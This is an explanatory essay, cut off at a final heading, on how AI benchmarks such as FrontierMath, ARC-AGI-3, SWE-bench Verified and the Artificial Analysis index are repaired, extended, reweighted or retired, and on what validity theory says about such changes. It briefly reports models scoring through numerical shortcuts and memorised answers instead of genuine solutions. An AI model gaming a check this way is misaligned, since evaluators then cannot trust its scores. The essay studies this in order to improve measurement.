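# Judging AI evaluation methods that are revised as models change

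## What does an AI evaluation measure, and why are its methods replaced?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or tends to do, by giving it tasks under set conditions and scoring the results. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring, so that researchers can compare many systems. Developers use benchmark scores to guide the training of their next models. Regulators have begun to use benchmarks too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. But the makers of many benchmarks correct, extend or abandon them, sometimes within a year, and everyone who relied on the old scores must then decide what they can still conclude from them.

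### The parts of a test result

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for the model of that name, claims a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics test. That score depends on five things.

A construct is the ability or tendency that the makers of a test want to measure. For FrontierMath, which is run by the research organisation Epoch AI, the construct is something like skill at research-level mathematics. Nobody can observe a construct directly. Epoch AI lets models write and run Python code while they work, so the scores reflect mathematical ability with computational tools rather than with pen and paper alone, as Our World in Data points out.

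An evaluation's items are its individual questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 in the current version, two of which are public. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each spending some weeks on a small research project in their own field and compressing the result into a question whose answer a program can check. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, points out that any such set is a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. One of its examples is AIME, an American school competition that forbids calculators. The competition's question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good AIME score would not predict how well a model calculates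 with large numbers.

The protocol is the set of fixed conditions under which models answer the items. Epoch AI gives every model the same written instructions and a Python tool that runs for at most 30 seconds per call and keeps nothing in memory between calls. It also limits each model to 1,000,000 tokens per problem (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write), and a model that reaches 660,000 must submit an answer in its next message.

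The scoring rule gives one point for a correct final answer and none for anything else. This kind of rule is the most common. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, while 17.1% had a language model judge some of the answers. Aggregation then turns the points into one number. Forty right answers out of 41 private problems make 97.6%, which 量子位 reports and OpenAI rounds up. Counting each problem as solved if any model has solved it in any run gives 100%.

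### One model, several scores

A change in any of these parts can move the score of a model that has itself stayed the same.

In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, without changing the prompt or the token limits. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored roughly 35% before the repair and about 72.5% after it. That jump is about as large as the repair could have produced. A score of 35% on the old version's 48 private problems is about 17 right answers. If the model then solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 out of 41, or 71%. The blog's comparison probably also reflects some luck between runs or some difference in settings.

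The protocol can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments that tests how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar task. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, the software that connects the model to the puzzles, and 38.3% in OpenAI's own. The harnesses differed in two settings. OpenAI's kept the model's chain of thought from one step to the next and summarised old context, while the official one discarded the chain of thought after each action and cut old context off. Sol's official score is below the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and its score in OpenAI's harness is above it. The harness later affected GPT-6 Astra's score too, which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives as 62.7% in the neutral harness and 99.9% in one adapted to its provider.

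The dispute over harnesses stems from a disagreement about what a benchmark should measure. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical setup, whereas the official ARC-AGI-3 rules are meant to measure the model without external aids. The choice between the two determines the test protocol and therefore the score.

A model's score also depends on how its answers are graded and how results are combined. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the grading of one problem, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It regraded the stored solutions, and five model configurations each gained a point, worth about two percentage points, without answering any problem again. Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index that combines results from many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*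 reports that Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the full index but trails it by 164 to 167 on the version built from software-engineering tests.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it on an unchanged model. Small differences between scores on a short test are hard to trust. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems by solving one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a lead that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* called statistically insignificant. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

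Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of a score. Theorists disagree about whether it belongs to the test or only to how people use it. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence of human-expert-level mathematical reasoning, which is much broader. A test can also be reliable without being valid. For example, if the answer key is wrong on one problem, a strong model that solves it correctly loses that point every time.

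Three narrower terms describe particular kinds of evidence. Criterion validity is agreement between a score and a separate measure that people care about. Tier 4 would have it if its scores agreed with working mathematicians' ratings of how much each model helps them. Predictive validity is criterion validity where the separate measure comes later. Tier 4 would have it if models with higher scores in January had helped to solve more open problems by December. Incremental validity is what a score adds to a prediction beyond simpler or cheaper measures. Tier 4 would have no incremental validity for predicting December's results if the models' release dates alone predicted them equally well.

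Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, analyzes answers to individual items rather than just the total score. It places test-takers' ability and items' difficulty on one scale. The further an AI model's ability lies above an item's difficulty, the more likely the model is to solve it. Many versions also estimate how sharply each item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The older classical approach measures an item's difficulty by the share of test-takers who solve it, so an item looks easier when stronger models take the test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, notes that item response theory in its usual form assumes that a single ability drives the answers, and that this assumption has to be checked.

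### Why makers revise their tests

The most visible reason evaluation methods are replaced is saturation, when the best models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55% on grade-school word problems, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By 2023 the same exam was easy for the company's top model. *MathArena* (2025) described GSM8K, a standard set of such word problems, and the harder MATH as largely saturated. Safety tests also saturate. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, by 2023 RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test for toxic output, could not distinguish between several versions of GPT, but researchers were still using it after 2024.

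Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath on 11 July 2025 and declared it saturated fourteen months later, in September 2026, when Astra reached 97.6%. 量子位 put the best score at release at about 5%. Five days after the release, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gave a score of 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or three problems out of 48. Most of the increase must come from better models, but the test also changed. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold because models increasingly ran over the limit. Nineteen of the original 50 problems also later needed correction or removal. If a perfect model had lost the point for each of those problems, it would have scored only 62%.

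Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, is harder to detect. Competition problems stay on the web for years, and *MathArena* confirmed contamination for AIME 2024. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark private, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not. Leaked answers would have raised the first figure relative to the second. But with so few problems, the difference is not statistically significant, and the comparison could have missed a modest leak.

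Faulty items are a third reason methods are replaced. Epoch AI had estimated, from second reviews of a random subsample, that about one in 20 FrontierMath problems contained an error, but the June 2026 repair dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Items can also become faulty after publication, when the facts behind a correct answer change.

Models can also earn points in ways the test's makers did not intend, because a rule that checks only the final answer gives a shortcut the same point as a full solution. Across all early runs, models had solved just three Tier 4 problems, and 量子位 notes that those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier AI systems found numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

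New kinds of AI system can require new evaluation formats. An agent is an AI system that works through many steps on its own and uses tools such as a web browser. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system had solved, and it was the only one with web search. A list of questions with one answer each can measure that advantage, but it can't show whether an agent recovers from a failed step or stays within its permissions. To test those abilities, the evaluation's makers have to build an environment in which the agent can act.

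The total score rarely shows which of these causes is at work. MMLU-Pro was designed as a harder successor to MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, yet newer models score higher on it than older models did on MMLU. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that without results for individual test items, nobody can tell whether the higher scores reflect ability, saturation or contamination.

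### Four kinds of revision

Revisions differ in how much of the old instrument survives them.

| Revision | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of items | The faulty items | Construct, protocol, scoring rule, aggregation and all sound items |
| Extension with harder items | New items at the top; the construct reaches further | The old items, the protocol and the scoring rule |
| Replacement by a different test | Items, protocol and scoring rule | At most the construct, in broad terms |
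| Reweighting of a composite index | The aggregation | Every component test and its scores |

FrontierMath has gone through the first three. The June 2026 repair left 31 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems unchanged. Tier 4 was an extension. Epoch AI added it to 300 problems in three easier tiers and reported it separately so that the older series of scores could continue.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is a different test that shares the FrontierMath name. It uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The test therefore needs no answer key, which could contain mistakes, and gives no credit for numerical shortcuts. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%.

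Reweighting can change a ranking without any new test runs. Lee's two rankings of Astra and Fable 5.1 suggest that giving software engineering more weight could put Fable 5.1 first. Changes to the protocol alone fit none of the four kinds, and often the only sign of them is a new version number. After the tenfold increase in the token budget, Epoch AI reran some recent, strong models and left the others with their old scores.

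Every revision raises three questions. The first is whether it was warranted. A wrong answer in the key is a good reason to repair a test, but disappointment with a model's score is not. The second is whether old results still count. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares Fable 5's score with the less than 10% that Claude Opus 4.5 reached in early 2026, before the test was repaired, so the repair may explain part of the difference. The third is whether the new method is better. Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems leaves later models far more room to improve than 97.6% on Tier 4 did, but a hard test can still be a poor measure of mathematical research.

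## What can justify a new test when no one knows the true score?

To show that a new test ranks models more correctly than the one it replaces, someone would have to know the correct ranking, and people learn how models rank only by testing them. If two coding tests put the same pair of models in opposite orders, a third can break the tie, but then somebody has to explain why people should trust the third more than the other two.

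Modest claims about a score can be justified without knowing the true ranking of models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes one such claim, a generalization inference, which goes from a model's performance on the items in a test to its expected performance on further items of the same kind. Let f be the model, x an item, y its correct answer, and ℓ a rule that gives 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The observed error on a test of n items is (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). The expected error is E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over the whole population from which the items came. By the law of large numbers, the observed error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the items are independent of the model (for instance, its developer did not train on them), are drawn independently from one population, and are numerous enough.

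Most people who quote a score go further, however, and take it as a measure of reasoning or software engineering ability. We cannot use the law of large numbers to tell whether the test's makers drew their items from the right population for that.

### How thermometry escaped the circle

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes the same difficulty in the history of heat. Mercury is a good fluid for a thermometer if it expands evenly as the temperature rises. To check this, an eighteenth-century experimenter had to know the temperature at every step, which required a thermometer. But every thermometer relied on some fluid whose expansion nobody had checked.

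According to Chang, investigators dealt with this problem by starting from a standard they knew to be poor, the human sense of hot and cold. They trusted the first tubes of fluid because the tubes agreed with the senses in obvious cases, such as ice and boiling water. The tubes also registered differences too small to feel and gave steady readings where the senses conflicted. For example, the same lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water. Investigators used the tube to correct the sense of touch in such cases, even though agreement with that sense had first given them reason to trust the tube.

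They corrected their fixed points in a similar way. Boiling water seemed constant enough to serve as a fixed point until better thermometers showed that its temperature varied with the air pressure and the vessel. Scale makers then moved the upper point to the steam above the water, at a stated pressure. Choosing a fluid took longer, because mercury, alcohol and air thermometers that agreed at the two fixed points disagreed in between. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without assuming anything about the true temperature. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different types of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed, even when he filled them with air at different densities.

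Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage starts from an earlier one and later corrects it. He claims only that investigators could see their instruments improve in precision, consistency and range, not that the process must arrive at the truth.

Much of this worked because the things being measured stayed the same. Water boiled the same way in 1840 as in 1740, whichever thermometer was used. AI developers, by contrast, train each new model with current benchmarks in mind, so a popular test changes the later models that take it. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that further training against a poorly chosen benchmark may amount to teaching to the test. An old model with public weights can still serve as a fixed point, because anyone who has stored it can run it on a new test. But it fixes only the lower part of the scale, and test makers usually write new tests for much more capable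 models.

In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace temperatures far above the boiling point of mercury by how much small pieces of clay shrank. His figures for molten iron were too high by many thousands of degrees Fahrenheit. Chang recounts that later investigators rejected Wedgwood's scale because several methods based on different physical effects, such as the expansion of platinum and the melting of ice, agreed much better with one another than with his. AI researchers can likewise compare several tests, but agreement among them is weaker evidence because the tests often share material. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks and 31.2% included items that language models had generated.

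In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists used thermodynamics to define temperature in a way that did not depend on any particular fluid. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what reasoning ability in a model is, so many have turned to psychology, where people have argued for seventy years about how to validate a measure without such a theory.

### Three accounts of validity

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations, which they called a nomological network. Some of these relations connect the construct to things people can observe, such as test scores, and others connect it to other constructs. A test of anxiety, for example, is valid to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts. They should rise before an exam, fall after successful treatment, and correlate more with other signs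 of anxiety than with vocabulary. When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow that the test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the experiment may have gone badly. Their account is still circular, but it requires a test to fit many relations at once rather than match a single correct ranking.

For Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on what people do with test scores. Messick defined it in 1989 as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on a test, and he included the social consequences of testing in that judgment. Kane turned the idea into a procedure, which Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt to machine learning. An evaluator states the intended inference, lists the conditions under which it would be valid, gathers evidence for and against each condition, narrows the inference to what the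 evidence supports, and then repeats the steps. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M of a set of models F, together with the assumptions A, implies the inference I, and most of the work is in justifying the assumptions.

Denny Borsboom and his colleagues objected in 2004 that all this had neglected measurement. On their causal account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because heat makes the fluid expand. Correlation is not enough, since people's weight correlates with their height but a bathroom scale does not measure height. On this account, validity is a property of the test and does not depend on how people use the scores.

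Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the causal and argument-based accounts as complementary. The causal account concerns what measurement is, and the argument-based account concerns how we can know that an inference from a measurement is sound. They follow the argument-based account. In a solo paper on claims that language models can reason, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) instead prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account. He argues that the causal account rests on strong assumptions about what exists. To accept a reasoning test on Borsboom's terms, a researcher has to believe that models contain something called reasoning, that it differs between them, and that it produces their scores. He also argues that the argument-based account, which he calls inferential, offers less substance for defining what a construct means.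 An evaluator could make a well-organized argument about "reasoning" while barely defining the word.

A defender of the argument-based account can reply that most users of a test don't need to define reasoning, because they want to know whether a model can do a particular job. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a test that measures reasoning poorly may still support a narrower claim. A network also needs stable relations, and the relations between AI tests may not outlast a generation of models, since training aimed at one popular test can break its correlation with the others. An evaluator can also use a network as evidence inside an argument.

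That last point seems right, and it makes the dispute less important. Freiesleben's objection still applies to broad constructs such as reasoning. Anyone who claims that a test measures reasoning has to say how reasoning relates to other things, which means building a network, even if they call it something else.

### One claim about coding

One example is the claim that FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test from the company Cognition, measures software engineering ability. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists 132 private tasks, each of which requires a change to an open-source project's code. The score comes from automated tests and a language-model judge that uses a rubric, and it falls to zero if the change fails a single blocking check. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026),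 describes the standard as whether the project's maintainers would be willing to merge the change.

Under Cronbach and Meehl's account, an evaluator would begin with predictions. If FrontierCode 2.0 measures software engineering ability, its scores should agree fairly well with scores on other coding tests and less well with scores on factual recall, and they should fall as the required code changes get larger. At least one comparison doesn't seem to fit the first prediction. According to IT之家, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, leads all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work through a computer's command line, with 67%. On FrontierCode 2.0 it scores 25.5%, below the 28% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, although its overall score across nine tests is 14 points higher than DeepSeek's. One model's results can't settle whether one of the two coding tests is a poor measure or whether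 it is wrong to treat software engineering as one ability. Command-line work and writing changes that a maintainer would accept could draw on different skills.

Kane's procedure leads to a narrower claim. Generalizing from the 132 tasks to similar tasks in similar projects requires only the sampling conditions for a generalization inference. Extending the claim to the private code of a bank or a hospital also requires evidence that open-source projects resemble such code in the ways that matter. The extension to software engineering in general is the weakest, because engineers also decide what to build, review other people's code and keep systems running for years. An evaluator who had only the FrontierCode scores could claim only something like "models with higher scores produce acceptable changes to open-source projects of this kind more often". That may be enough for a company that wants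 exactly such changes.

On the causal account, the evaluator has to ask what produces the scores. The tasks are private but the projects are public, so a model may have seen the real fix during training and remember it. An experimenter could rename the functions and reorganise the files until a remembered fix no longer worked. If the scores stayed about the same, memory could not be the main cause. The experimenter would still have to rule out other causes, such as a harness that suits one developer's models. Even then, the results would not show that a single ability produces the scores.

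The accounts also differ over what would justify replacing an earlier version of the test, though none of the three requires a true ranking of models. Cronbach and Meehl would look for a new version whose scores fit the expected relations better. Kane would want the intended inference restated, because a new scoring rule can change what the scores support. Borsboom would ask whether the new version removes a rival cause of high scores.

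### What benchmark makers report

Few published benchmarks are supported by this much argument. The review by Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six machine-learning and language-processing conferences, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. The team then used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to narrow them to 522, after checking its decisions against human labels on 50 papers. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445. For each of these, they recorded how its authors defined the phenomenon being tested, chose the tasks, scored the answers and supported their claims.

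Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. This leaves about 41% of all the papers with a definition that most researchers would accept. Benchmarks of alignment, which is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, often had contested targets such as "harmlessness".

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. The reviewers set a low standard for this, accepting even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. About a third of the papers (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others of similar phenomena, which is the most basic evidence for a nomological network. Slightly fewer (31.2%) made a comparison with a more realistic setting, which bears on the extrapolation step in Kane's procedure.

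These percentages are fairly rough. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their chance-corrected agreement across 30 questions averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect. A different panel might have put the share with validity evidence noticeably above or below one half. The review also covers only conference papers, whereas many of the tests that developers quote most come from companies.

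Bean and colleagues recommend that authors who improve an existing benchmark report how models perform on the old and new versions and explain how each modification improves construct validity.

### Artificial Analysis changes its index

Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of about ten tests, which it calls a "more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric". Developers care about their place on it. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) notes that Google mentioned Gemini 4 Carbon's first place on the index in the second sentence of its October 2026 announcement of the model.

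On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of version 4.1.1 of its index with 66 points. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later that week. An assessment that OODA Loop carried in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* said Astra performed about as well on the index as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.5 times the price per token. That assessment almost certainly refers to version 4.1.1, because both later versions clearly separate the two models. Version 4.2, released on 4 September, placed Astra second, four points ahead of Sol. Version 4.3 followed within days and placed Astra level with Fable 5.1 and six points ahead of Sol.

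| Model (strongest setting) | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 (1st) | 53 (joint 1st) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (2nd) | 51 (3rd) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 (3rd) | 50 (4th) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 (joint 4th) | 47 (6th) |
| GPT-6 Astra | about level with Sol | 53 (joint 1st) |

The four models with exact scores on both versions each lost between 12 and 14 points, although the models themselves had not changed, and they kept their order. Sol's rank also fell because Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 now scored above it. The striking change was Astra's rise from about level with Sol to a tie for first place.

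A critic could say that Artificial Analysis changed its test because the answer looked wrong. OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had scored no better than the model before it, and within days it was joint first. The handling of GDPval-AA v2 gives this criticism some support. That test covers tasks from 44 occupations and rates models by Elo, based on head-to-head comparisons of their work. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra scored about 45 points below Sol on it. The test made up 20% of the index in June and 10% in version 4.3, and version 5 dropped it. Over the same period, the firm added AA-Briefcase, its own test of long office projects, which makes up 15% of version 4.3 and on which Astra scored about 90 points above Sol. Astra's lower score on GDPval-AA v2 was also not obviously an error, because Astra took 24 turns per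 task where Sol took 45 and may have done less thorough work.

Artificial Analysis gave other reasons. It said it had been planning version 5 for months and had held back changes to keep the index stable while developers launched major models. It then brought some of the changes forward because the leading models were improving so quickly. It argued that each change "stands on its own merits," citing harder and more realistic tasks, less saturation, and more private test sets, which developers cannot train on.

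Some of these reasons hold up without reference to Astra. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as saturated. Version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0. Fable 5.1 had already reached 91.4% on the old test and scores 52.0% on the new one. The wish for private test sets explains less. GDPval-AA v2 is public, which might justify cutting its weight, but GDP.pdf, a test of reading long documents added in version 4.2, is also public and received a 10% weight.

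The published component scores also show where Astra's six-point lead over Sol came from. In the new material, Terminal-Bench 4.0 contributes about 1.9 points (a 19.2-point lead weighted at 10%), and GDP.pdf and AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, add roughly 0.4 each. Another two points come from AA-Omniscience, which was in the index before September. On that test Astra's hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was 51% against Sol's 92%. The rest is the net effect of the other tests, including AA-Briefcase, which added to Astra's lead, and GDPval-AA v2, which reduced it. So Astra also did better than Sol on some of the old material. Their earlier tie must have depended partly on how much weight the old index gave to the tests where Astra did worse, and neither those weights nor the new ones are the true ones.

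No public evidence shows that Astra's result prompted the changes. But the firm made them after the result was public, so the announcement alone cannot rule out that possibility.

Version 5, in late October, raised the same question about a different model. According to Pearl, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell to ninth place a week after entering the index in fourth. Astra rose from 53 to 57, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* confirms the new score. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, dropped from at least 42 on version 4.3 to 32. A reader therefore cannot convert old scores into new ones by adding or subtracting a constant. The reported gap between the best open-weight model and the leader widened from 3 points to 12, but this counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Among models with released weights, the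 best was 26 points behind the leader.

IT之家 attributes the fall of the open-weight models to the switch to private questions, which it says removed points that developers had gained by optimising for public ones. Private tests and hidden answers now make up 60% of the index. The component scores fit this explanation poorly. Kimi's widest gaps were on two tests that Artificial Analysis lists as public: HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, where it scored 37% against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scored 34% against Astra's 63%. Pearl reports another explanation from the physicist Stephen Hsu, that Chinese laboratories had not made mathematics and science a priority. Version 5 also raised the weight of science from 20% to 25%. If Hsu is right, Kimi's old and new ranks were both accurate for the version of the index that produced them, and the new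 version puts more emphasis on science.

### Correcting a test or fitting it to expectations

An odd result is a good reason to inspect a test. Thermometer makers, too, looked hardest at the instruments with strange readings. But inspecting a test only when its results are unwelcome can bias it. Suppose a test has twenty faulty items, ten that favour model A and ten that favour model B. An evaluator who expects A to win, and looks for faults only when A loses, will tend to find the ten that favour B. Each repair is correct, but the faults that favour A remain, so the repaired test is more biased than the original.

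Criteria fixed in advance protect against this. A test maker could announce that it will drop a test from the index once the five best models score within measurement error of one another. Such a rule would have removed a saturated test whether or not its removal helped Astra. Artificial Analysis came close to this in August, with version 4.1.1. It replaced the language models that graded three of its tests and chose the new grader for its strong agreement with human judgment, a standard someone can apply without knowing which model will gain. Most models moved by less than a point, and the firm reported the largest gain, 2.7 points for Muse Spark 1.2.

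A public, dated plan would have done the most to answer the critic of the September changes. If Artificial Analysis had published its list of new tests and weights in July, nobody could have suspected that Astra's score had shaped them. This protection matters more for weights than for test items, because mathematicians can usually agree that an answer key is wrong, but no fact settles whether office work should count for 25% or 30% of intelligence. Physicists often choose their analysis method before they see the result, and an evaluator could similarly set weights using component scores with the models' names hidden.

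Reporting each change separately for the same set of models would also help. Artificial Analysis announced versions 4.2 and 4.3 without showing old and new index scores side by side, so readers could not tell how much of Astra's rise came from new tests and how much from new weights. A revised test is more convincing if it passes a check that played no part in its design, such as predicting how models do on tasks outside the index.

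Criteria fixed in advance cannot cover every fault, because models earn points in ways no one foresaw. When such a fault appears, the test maker can give the disputed items, along with a few sound ones for comparison, to reviewers who have not seen how any model scored on them. If the reviewers also pick out the disputed items as faulty, the test maker has a reason to remove them that does not depend on which models were ahead.

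## How can one tell that an old test has stopped working?

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted test of AI coding, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Either the leading models had nearly stopped improving at this kind of work, or the tasks they still failed were flawed. Total scores are consistent with both explanations, so OpenAI, which published the test in 2024, re-examined the tasks.

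Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug report or feature request that the developers of an open-source Python project have already dealt with. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it must change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. Some of the tests check the fix, and others check that nothing else has broken. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a more reliable subset of the older SWE-bench. Engineers reviewed 1,699 of the older tasks, with three assigned to each task, and OpenAI kept 500.

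### Bunched scores and low ceilings

The easiest sign to see is that the leading models' scores have converged. If the best three finish within a point of each other on 500 tasks, chance alone could reverse their order. But scores can also converge because the models are about equally good. A harder test of similar work can help show which is the case. If the models' scores separate there, the old test was probably failing to measure a difference between them.

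Faulty items can make scores bunch together well below 100%. Suppose a fraction f of the items reject every correct answer, and a model can solve a share p of the tasks. If the faults are spread evenly, the model scores (1 − f)p. On a sound test, models that can solve 90% and 60% of the tasks are 30 points apart. With f = 0.42, they score about 52% and 35%, only 17 points apart, and no model can score above 58%. The stronger model loses more points because it would have earned points on more of the faulty items.

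Repeated runs give a rough idea of where a test's ceiling lies. In October 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and counted a problem as solved if any run had solved it. The total appeared to level off below 50%. Adding every other model's stored runs brought it to 57%, and Epoch AI guessed that these models would stay below 70% however many times they were run. A problem that no model ever solves may be too hard or may be faulty, and you can't tell which from repeated runs. Eight months later, Epoch AI reported errors in 42% of the problems, so many that had looked too hard were probably faulty.

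### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI picked the tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

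In 49 of the 82 tasks, the hidden tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution need not have. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails with an import error. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked functions that the description leaves out. For example, one fix to the mathematics library SymPy dealt with three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the task description covers only one. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

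The audit found 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16.4% of the full set of 500 is faulty. The audit gives no useful maximum, because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% fault rate among the 138 audited tasks can't be applied to the rest, because OpenAI chose those 138 based on models' failures, and a test that rejects correct solutions is a common cause of failure. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* nevertheless reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, which would be 297 tasks.

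If no solution could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best model's 80.9%. That would explain much of the slowdown, but models did pass some tasks that should have been nearly impossible.

### Answers from memory

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Together they are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. One task comes from the web framework Django, and its tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Unfair tasks can help show that a test has stopped working, because a model that passes one may be using information that the task did not provide.

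OpenAI also looked for memorized answers directly. It used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had access to the real fix and had 15 turns to try different prompts. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the responses contained, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of real tasks or fixes. Gemini, given only a task's identifier, returned the corrected line of code and its exact position in the file.

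A check like this can show that a model has seen an item, but it can't rule this out when the model recites nothing, since a different prompt might have worked. It also doesn't measure how much memorization raised the model's score. OpenAI says models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but doesn't estimate the effect on their scores. Researchers could estimate it by comparing scores on these tasks with scores on similar tasks written after the models' training ended.

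### Items that strong models fail more often

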